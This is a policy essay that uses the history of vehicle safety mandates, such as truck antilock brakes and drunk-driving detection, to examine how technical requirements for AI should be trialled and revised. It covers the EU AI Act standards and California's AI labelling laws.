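A heavy truck that brakes too hard can lock its wheels, skid and jackknife. In 1975 NHTSA began requiring trucks to stop within a set distance from 60 miles an hour without locking any wheel for more than a moment. The standard did not name a device, but to meet it many manufacturers had to fit much stronger brakes and an antilock system, in which a small computer on each axle detects that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake.

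Truck makers and operators challenged the standard in court. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the standard as an antilock requirement in practice, regardless of what the agency called it.

The court agreed that trucks needed better brakes. Two studies commissioned by NHTSA had found that preventing jackknifing and wheel lockup would make the roads substantially safer. Some cars and aircraft already had antilock devices, and some trucks could easily stop within the required distance. But NHTSA knew very little about how reliable the new systems would be in service. Its only reliability testing of the new parts before the rule took effect was one study that left out stops at higher speeds. It otherwise relied on what some manufacturers told it and on the absence of reported accidents.

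Problems began with mass production. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Radio interference could make the antilock malfunction and the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lights did not come on when the system had failed, and others flashed constantly until somebody disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived. Consolidated Freightways, a haulage company, checked its new trailers and found that 65% of the antilock devices malfunctioned. The figure was 48% in a later check and 59% in one by General Motors. These checks covered few vehicles, but NHTSA had hardly any data of its own to compare with them, having tested only three tractor-trailers after the rule took effect.

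A truck with a broken antilock system could be more dangerous than an older truck without one. Manufacturers had made the front brakes stronger on the assumption that the antilock would work, and when it failed, those brakes could pull the truck to one side or lock the wheels. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it gives an agent access to a bank's systems because it expects a monitor to catch the agent's mistakes. If the monitor fails silently, the bank is worse off than if it had neither the monitor nor the agent.

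NHTSA responded to the complaints. It suspended the rule for buses for a year, and by 1976 it had lengthened the permitted stopping distance from the 217 feet it first proposed in 1970 to 293 feet. The court still found the standard "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect". In April 1978, about three years after the rule first applied to trucks, the court struck down the stopping distances from 60 miles an hour, which removed the need for antilock. NHTSA could require antilock again once it had better evidence that the brakes were reliable and safe in use.

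The truckers also objected to the cost, but the court based its decision on safety. Witnesses told NHTSA that antilock brakes added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck, and a White House council estimated that the standard could cost $400 million a year in capital alone.

### The same device, twenty years later

American manufacturers stopped developing antilock systems for heavy vehicles after the ruling. One of them, A-C Sparkplug, cut production from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). A mandate creates customers for a device, as supporters of mandates say, but those customers can disappear if the mandate is withdrawn.

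Manufacturers elsewhere kept making antilock brakes, and by 1987 about 4.5% of trucks and tractors in Western Europe had them, although the law there did not yet require them. NHTSA used European and Australian experience to predict between 4 and 20 faults in a two-year trial of 200 American tractors in ordinary service. The trial ran from 1989 to 1991 and produced 19 faults. If all 200 tractors ran for the full two years, that is about four faults per 1,000 trucks a month, at least twice the rate NHTSA had estimated for Europe. Even so, the brakes were far more reliable than the earlier devices, which often arrived broken or failed soon afterwards.

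NHTSA also tested vehicles on a dry track with the antilock system switched on and off. Every stop with the system on was stable. The system improved stopping distances by as much as 47% for a tractor without a trailer, but by only 4% in one test of a fully loaded vehicle. Between 10% and 15% of crashes involving heavy combination vehicles involved jackknifing or some other loss of control under braking, so the possible benefit was large.

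In 1991 Congress told the government to look at truck brakes again. NHTSA issued a new antilock rule in March 1995, which applied to tractors from March 1997, almost 19 years after the court's decision. The new rule did not push manufacturers towards the aggressive front brakes of the 1970s. It required warning lamps in the cab, and a sister agency proposed that operators keep the systems working.

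The 1975 standard specified a result rather than a device, and it failed. The 1995 rule lasted while expressly requiring antilock brakes, which critics of device mandates might not expect. NHTSA considered it impractical to rely on a pure performance standard, which would have needed separate tests for many loads, speeds and road surfaces. It therefore required the device and added one test for tractors, in which they had to brake on a slippery curve at 30 miles an hour.

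NHTSA defined an antilock system broadly, as one that measures how the wheels are turning and adjusts the brakes in response. This allowed new designs but excluded cheaper non-electronic devices that could not sense wheel slip, and their makers objected. A man later petitioned the agency to remove the rule, claiming that antilock brakes on tractor-trailers increased fatal crashes, but the agency denied his petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*.

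For these two rules, whether anyone had tried the equipment in ordinary service seems to have mattered more than whether the rule specified a device or a result. NHTSA could have run its 200-tractor trial in 1973 and would probably have found the faults at a much lower cost. Few of the AI techniques that legislators want to require have had a comparable trial.

### Drunk-driving detection and automatic braking

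In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require a device that did not yet exist in a usable form. New cars would have to detect, without the driver doing anything, when the driver was impaired or over the legal alcohol limit, and then prevent or limit driving. Congress gave NHTSA three years to issue the rule, and up to three more if it could not write a standard that met the 1966 act.

In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an estimate that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in effect. That is over four-fifths of the 2023 deaths, so the estimate can be right only if nearly every car has a detector and the detectors seldom miss.

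NHTSA found no product on the market that detects alcohol both accurately and passively. Accuracy matters more than usual in this case because sober trips vastly outnumber drunk ones. The agency cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of drunk driving. Suppose every car had a detector that was right 99.9% of the time, for sober and drunk drivers alike:

Drunk trips stopped: 127 million × 0.999 ≈ 127 million

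Sober trips stopped: 226.9 billion × 0.001 ≈ 227 million

If a device that blocks drunk drivers were 99.9% accurate, nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. Someone who made 1,000 sober trips a year would be stranded about once, perhaps on the way to a hospital. NHTSA gives a lower estimate of errors at this accuracy, millions to tens of millions a year, but doesn't show its calculation. The agency also says it knows of no technology whose developers claim to come close to 99.9%.

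What a car should do after detecting alcohol is also unsettled. The system can keep a parked car from starting, but stopping a moving car in a traffic lane could cause a crash. The agency is still developing a way to test detectors, including a machine that imitates a drunk person's breath.

Congress has argued over the law ever since. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against blocking its funding (CBT News, *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*). In June the House Appropriations Committee adopted a similar amendment by 33 votes to 26 (Breitbart News, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). MADD objected that under the amendment the transport secretary "may study" the technology instead of having to require it. The committee attached the amendment to a transport spending bill (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill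 Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026), the same kind of bill the House had used against the interlock in 1974.

Opponents call the device a "kill switch" and warn of government control over private cars. MADD replies that the law does not authorise remote shutdown or tracking. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the law, NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule as of 24 October 2026.

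Five years after Congress acted, its order has put no faulty detectors into cars, because the 1966 act keeps NHTSA from requiring anything impracticable. There is also little sign that the order has sped up the technology's development. The main research programme began in 2008, before the order, and NHTSA identified only one announced plan to put camera-based alcohol detection into production cars. Engineers had at least been experimenting with catalysts for years before Congress set the emission limits that led to the catalytic converter.

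Automatic emergency braking is further along, but regulators may also delay its deadline. A 2024 rule requires new cars to have more capable systems that brake at up to 90 miles an hour to avoid another vehicle and up to 45 to avoid a pedestrian. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The agency's head said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

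### Four causes of failure

Of the five requirements compared in the table, Congress or a court ended two, two stayed in force, and the drunk-driving rule has not taken effect yet.

| Requirement | Evidence beforehand | Main difficulty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | One trial in hired cars | Drivers resented it | Congress banned the requirement after 14 months |
| Truck antilock brakes, 1975 | Good evidence of need, almost none of reliability | Devices failed in service | A court struck the rule down after three years |
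| Automatic protection in cars, from 1987 models | Automatic belts on sale since 1975 | Belts were awkward, and people forgot the lap belt | Carmakers switched to airbags under the same rule |
| Truck antilock brakes, 1997 | Use in Europe and a trial of 200 tractors | Some operators and manufacturers objected to the cost | The rule survived a petition to remove it |
| Drunk-driving detection, ordered in 2021 | No passive device accurate enough | The technology is not ready | No rule proposed by late October 2026 |

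Unreliable equipment is the easiest cause to guard against. A trial in ordinary service would probably have exposed the faults in the 1975 truck brakes. An equivalent trial for AI would be a shutdown drill, or an audit of how many labels on AI-generated content remain after it is posted to social media. The trial has to cover the whole system, because the antilock devices became dangerous only in combination with the new brakes.

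Public rejection is harder to detect in a trial. The interlock worked and was technically one of the better devices of its time. It failed because it immediately penalized drivers for something they did not consider wrong, when no state required them to wear belts. Belt use reached 75% by 2002, largely because states passed belt laws and police enforced them. With those laws in place, the Transportation Research Board thought in 2004 that new reminder technology was worth exploring again. The interlock may have been technically ready before the public was willing to accept it, and legislators cannot solve that problem by waiting for a better device.

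A device can also pass its test and still harm people whom the test left out. First-generation airbags protected adults in crash tests but could injure or kill a child or small adult sitting close to them, which led to a redesign in the late 1990s. California's furniture flammability standard, TB 117, prescribed no chemicals, but in practice manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants to the foam. The test measured how the foam burned but not how the chemicals might affect people who lived with the furniture. Text watermark detectors pose a similar risk to students who write short passages.

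The way a law is drafted can create perverse incentives. New Jersey's 2002 smart-gun law required dealers to sell handguns that only an authorised user can fire, but the requirement would begin only after someone had brought such guns to market. Opponents of the mandate therefore had a reason to keep smart guns out of shops, so the law discouraged sales of the guns it was meant to promote.

A conditional mandate can also have good side effects. The 1984 decision on automatic protection allowed the government to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers set up an organisation to lobby for such laws. They missed the target, but by 1992 state belt laws covered 93% of the population, and these laws became one of the most effective ways of getting people to buckle up. The 1984 condition rewarded companies for promoting a different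 safety measure, rather than for holding a safety device back as New Jersey's did. An AI law that required a safeguard as soon as one developer had shown it to be feasible would, like New Jersey's, reward companies for holding safeguards back.

### The missing denominator

A list of failed mandates cannot show how often mandates fail, because four reversals would be a poor record among 20 requirements but a very good one among 400. Failures also attract court cases, news reports and histories, while hardly anyone writes about the rules that work. NHTSA pointed out in 1995 that its standards also require lamps, mirrors and seat belts, which few people would now call premature.

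To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to list every device that an agency required over some period, including the unremarkable ones, follow each for the same number of years, and decide what counts as a reversal. The 1975 brake standard clearly counts because a court struck it down. Automatic braking and the automatic belt are harder to classify. The two-year delay to automatic braking could be a failure or sensible management, and the automatic belt disappeared without any change in the law.

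Counting reversals would also undercount failures. When researchers tested the short seat-belt chime in the 1970s, they found no measurable effect, but it was still compulsory almost 30 years later because it didn't annoy anyone enough to provoke a campaign. Congress banned the interlock even though it worked. A rule's survival therefore depends partly on how much it bothers people, and an AI safeguard that does nothing but imposes little burden could last a very long time.

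The truck brakes are the most informative case because comparing two mandates for the same device avoids some of these problems. But the device and the evidence had both improved by 1995, so the comparison cannot show which improvement kept the second rule in force.

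## How technical mandates are revised, and how fast

After a court struck down NHTSA's first antilock standard for trucks, the agency took almost 17 years to issue another. AI regulators will need to move faster, since Anthropic says methods for testing models go out of date within months. Lawmakers can keep a technical requirement current by making officials revisit it on a set date, leaving the details to an agency or committee, or letting firms change methods without a change in the law.

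### A model of the revision lag

The revision lag is the time between the arrival of a better method and the day the law stops requiring the old one. Suppose a better method arrives every *T* months and the law catches up *L* months later. As long as *L* is shorter than *T*, the law names an outdated method for this share of the time:

L / T

If a better method appears every 18 months, a law updated 6 months after each new method appears is outdated a third of the time. If the update takes 24 months, the law is always outdated, because by the time it requires a method, that method's successor has been available for six months.

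In the model, the share of time a law is outdated also depends on how often officials review it. If they review it once a year and need three months to change it, a new method waits six months on average for the next review and three more for the new rule, so the law is outdated about half the time. If they review it every five years, it is outdated about nine-tenths of the time.

Nobody has measured *T* for AI safety methods, and progress is rarely so regular. In the model, every outdated rule is also equally bad. In practice, a rule requiring an old method does little harm if the method still works and firms may add the new one. It does a lot of harm if attackers have learned to defeat the old method or the law forbids replacing it.

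### Sunset dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An outdated rule can then lapse without being repealed, but so can a useful one, and firms may delay investment if they expect a rule to lapse. Legislators can also renew a rule without examining it.

Sunset clauses also need careful drafting. SB 1000, the September 2026 amendment to California's labelling law, exempts assistive technology, such as voice tools for people who cannot speak, until 1 January 2029. A provider that falsely claims the exemption risks a $50,000 penalty, which expires on the same day as the exemption. But the ban on false claims has no end date, and the law's general penalty does not cover it, so from 2029 the ban will apparently have no penalty of its own.

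A scheduled review leaves the rule in force and requires officials to reconsider it by a set time. The main weakness is that officials may skip the review, or carry it out and change nothing. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 reported American initiatives for revising rules. Six came with a promise of reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place.

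### Planned adaptation in practice

McCray and colleagues looked for what they call planned adaptation, in which a government commits in advance to reconsider a rule and also works to produce new evidence for that decision. Only five of the 32 programmes qualified. Those five covered air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

Congress, for example, required the EPA to review its health standards for major air pollutants every five years, starting in 1980. EPA scientists summarise the latest research on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider changing the standard.

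For airborne particles, these reviews changed what the EPA regulated as well as how strictly. Early policy targeted visible black smoke, so the standard counted all suspended particles. After studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, the EPA focused on those under 10 micrometres across, and later on those under 2.5. Congress also gave the agency more research money than the EPA had requested, and the National Academies helped focus a ten-year research programme on the main gaps in knowledge.

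The reviews often ran late, and several began only after lawsuits. Still, the benefits were probably very large. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that the Clean Air Act produced about three-quarters of the benefits of American federal regulation, and that particle controls produced about 90% of that share, or roughly two-thirds of the total.

NHTSA's programme failed the test set by McCray and colleagues. The agency studied how its past safety rules had worked and published a series of reports, but the staff they interviewed did not know of any report that had led it to adjust a rule. The researchers call this "learning without changing". The short seat-belt chime fits this description, because it stayed compulsory for decades after a study found no measurable effect.

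Reviews also need steady funding. Experts used to update American nutrition standards about every five years, but after the programme lost its core funding in 1995, they could do so only when several sponsors agreed to pay. An AI law that requires annual reviews but doesn't fund the tests they rely on could have the same problem.

### Agencies, standards committees and codes

Under delegated rulemaking, the legislature sets the goal and an agency writes the technical rule. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would have the Department of Homeland Security issue a new shutdown rule every year. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but it needs expert staff, and a court may reject its rule, as the truck-brake case showed. The rule may also change before firms have finished complying with it.

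The EU relies heavily on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to turn a law's general requirements into technical specifications. If the Commission finds that a standard fits the law, it lists the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so the authority has to show that the company does not comply.

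A company may use another method, but it loses the presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard, though voluntary, can therefore hold a method in place much as a safe harbour does.

Codes of practice are quicker to write but give firms less protection. The European code on marking AI content took only about six months to go from first draft to final version. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance once officials have judged it adequate, but it creates no presumption of conformity. Firms can also withdraw from a voluntary code, which gives them some influence over the next version.

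### Dated editions and open wording

A law that cites a technical standard often cites a specific edition. American federal agencies must do this when they incorporate a private standard into a regulation, so a later edition has no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. This stops a private committee from changing the law by itself, but it also means the law can go on requiring an edition that the publisher has replaced.

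The European system has a similar gap. EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first standard written to support the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after a Commission decision. If a second edition took as long, for three months companies would have to choose between the improved text and the one that gave them legal protection.

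Later AI standards may need second editions soon after the first. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write them, have adopted an exceptional fast track. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies will get the standards sooner, but an edition could carry the presumption of conformity while CEN and CENELEC are still working on its known faults.

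Lawmakers can avoid citing a dated edition of a standard by using wording that also covers later ones. SB 1000, for instance, refers to recognised industry standards without naming one. A new edition can count as soon as industry recognises it, but the law doesn't specify who decides when that has happened. The wording also favours established standards, since a new one has few users at first, even if it is better.

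"State of the art" wording, as in the AI Act's red-teaming duty, also keeps a requirement current without amendment, but it leaves firms just as unsure as a broad duty does about what is enough to comply.

The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly solves this by adding a test of results. Safeguards against AI systems producing intimate images of people without their consent are adequate if they match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so a popular filter that fails to do this would not be enough.

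An equivalence clause lets a firm use a different method, without waiting for the law to be revised, once it shows that the method protects at least as well as the required one. Showing this could take weeks for encryption, because experts agree on how to measure its strength, but years for human oversight, because inspectors lack an accepted test.

The Omnibus applies the same idea to whole laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where AI embedded in certain products is exempt from parts of the AI Act because other EU product law protects people equally well. The exemptions must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection, but the Commission will have to compare rules for medical devices or toys with rules for AI, and there may be no common measure for comparing them.

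### How California revised its labelling law

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in September 2024, to take effect on 1 January 2026. It required large providers to offer a free detection tool, put a hidden label in images, video and audio, and give users the option of adding a visible one.

AB 853, signed on 13 October 2025, postponed the start of SB 942 to 2 August 2026. It also added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. Platforms had to detect and display information about where content came from, but only if the information followed widely adopted standards. SB 942 didn't require AI providers to use such standards, so a provider could comply with a label that platforms had no duty to detect.

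By 2026 the original text of SB 942 also no longer accurately described the leading methods of recording where content came from, according to Senator Josh Becker, who wrote it. His SB 1000 was meant to fix this before the law took effect. The Senate passed the bill by 33 votes to 1, and nobody had registered opposition when an Assembly committee considered it in June. An urgency clause meant it would take effect as soon as the governor signed it. But he did not sign it until 30 September, when the old version had been in force for 59 days. Without AB 853's postponement, the old version would have been in force for 272 days.

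SB 1000 mixed technical corrections with policy choices.

| Change in SB 1000 | Reason or effect | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| A "disclosure verification tool" replaces the "AI detection tool" | The new name fits a tool that reads labels; providers may use another company's | Mostly technical |
| Labels must comply or interoperate with recognised standards | Platforms can read them | Technical |
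| Cropping, resizing and similar edits no longer count as alterations | Ordinary edits don't trigger a label | Mostly technical |
| Labels give "version information" instead of a "version number" | Allows other ways of identifying a version | Technical |
| Providers no longer have to offer a visible label | Becker thought visible labels made unlabelled content look authentic | Policy |
| The threshold of one million monthly users disappears | Small providers are now covered | Policy |
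| Television, film and streaming services lose their exemption | More companies are covered | Policy |
| Assistive technology is exempt until 2029 | Labels could reveal a disability or make a person's own words look synthetic | Policy |
| Providers must notify or cut off licensees who break the rules, and report some to the attorney general | Changes who polices other firms' use of a model | Policy |

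The detection tool requirement changed less than the tool's new name suggests. Morrison Foerster notes that providers must still offer a free tool that lets people check whether the provider's system created or altered a file. The duty therefore remains, in a form better suited to software that reads labels.

Technical bills can also easily carry policy changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of the user threshold among the bill's "minor adjustments", although that change brought every publicly accessible generative AI system in the state under the law. In June, after talks with industry, Becker agreed to leave the entertainment exemption alone, but the final version of the bill narrowed it to video games.

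The technical changes also involved policy judgments. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected to leaving "minor modifications" out of a file's history. Whether cropping is minor depends on the picture, since it can remove important details such as a person holding a gun.

SB 1000 also ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the new text allows. This protects a provider from penalties for breaching a duty that the legislature has since dropped. At $5,000 a day, a provider that never offered the visible label could have owed $295,000 for the 59 days. But the clause treats firms that ignored a workable duty better than those that spent money to obey it. If legislators often did this, firms would have a reason to put off complying until the next amendment.

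SB 942 and SB 1000 were two years apart. If labelling methods change every 18 months, a law revised every two years would be out of date more than half the time on average, even if each revision adopted the newest method. California avoided most of the harm by delaying the law's start, but this also postponed the parts that did not need correcting. More changes may follow. When the law started, the legislature was considering a bill to rework the platform duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

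### Europe's late standards

The EU AI Act left the technical detail of its rules for high-risk systems to standards, which were not ready in time. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start. By January 2026 several were expected only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, and the Commission was drafting guidelines in case the standards did not arrive.

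Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blamed the scale of the work and disputes over working methods, participation and governance. He saw a conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards that most experts could accept. CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, on how a company manages quality, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

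In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Companies would then not have had to comply before they had guidance on how to do so. But the link could also have given them a reason to delay the standards, since their experts sit on the committees that draft them. The final Omnibus instead set fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were originally due to start.

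Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who want strict rules can also complain that moving a deadline does not improve the requirement behind it.

The delay also increases the number of systems that are exempt from the new rules. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Like the American rules that exempted old power plants, this exemption gives companies a reason to leave an existing product alone, even if a change would make it safer.

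The EU's reference documents for industrial pollution follow a much slower cycle. The 2010 directive aims for a new version of each document within eight years of the last, and national authorities then have up to four years to update existing plants' permits. A technique that became available just after one edition might therefore take about 12 years to affect some permits. The delay does less harm than it might because the documents lead to emission limits rather than compulsory techniques, and because industrial equipment often runs for decades.

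| Process | Start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| European marking code | First draft to final version | About 6 months |
| Digital Omnibus | Proposal to entry into force | About 8 months |
| California's labelling law | SB 942 to SB 1000 | 24 months |
| First European AI standard | Commission's request to legal effect | 41 months |
| Industrial reference documents | One edition to the deadline for permits under the next | Up to about 12 years, if on schedule |

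These times are not strictly comparable, because the code and the standard were new texts and revising them should be quicker. Even so, the EU postponed its rules faster than its standards bodies could explain how to meet them. Legislators who rely on standards to keep a law flexible should not assume that the standards can be changed faster than the law.

### Lobbying, weakening and uncertainty

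If officials can easily improve a rule, they can also easily weaken it. The Omnibus was a response to late standards and other difficulties in applying the Act, but it also relaxed a duty that needed no technical standard. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Revisions can also strengthen a law. The Omnibus banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and SB 1000 extended California's law to small providers.

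Frequent revision favours groups that can afford to take part every time. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups may oppose reopening rules because they expect to be outspent. They also suggest that companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to changes that upset their plans. Regulators are reluctant too, partly because they have small budgets and fear looking weak. They also find it harder to punish a firm for breaking a rule that may soon be relaxed.

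Standards committees are especially hard for outsiders to follow. A complainant asked the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, to examine the transparency of the AI standards process and the mix of experts on the committee. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing who attends and whom they work for would make companies' influence easier to see without excluding them from the committees, which need their expertise.

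In all five successful programmes described by McCray and colleagues, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who changed the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents but cannot rewrite aviation rules. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting its recommendations. Authorities have since carried out more than 80% of its recommendations across all kinds of transport. An AI accident board could similarly publish its findings even when the regulator or the industry would prefer to keep a rule unchanged.

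Legislators can also limit what a quick revision may do. They could let an agency replace a required method whenever evidence shows that another protects at least as well, but reserve for themselves any change that lowers protection or alters who must comply. Firms could have a fixed period to switch, such as the four months the EU gave providers of older systems under its marking rules. This arrangement would work well for a change like "version information". It would be harder to apply to California's visible labels, because Becker thought removing the requirement would mislead fewer people, while the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy considered such labels the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from.
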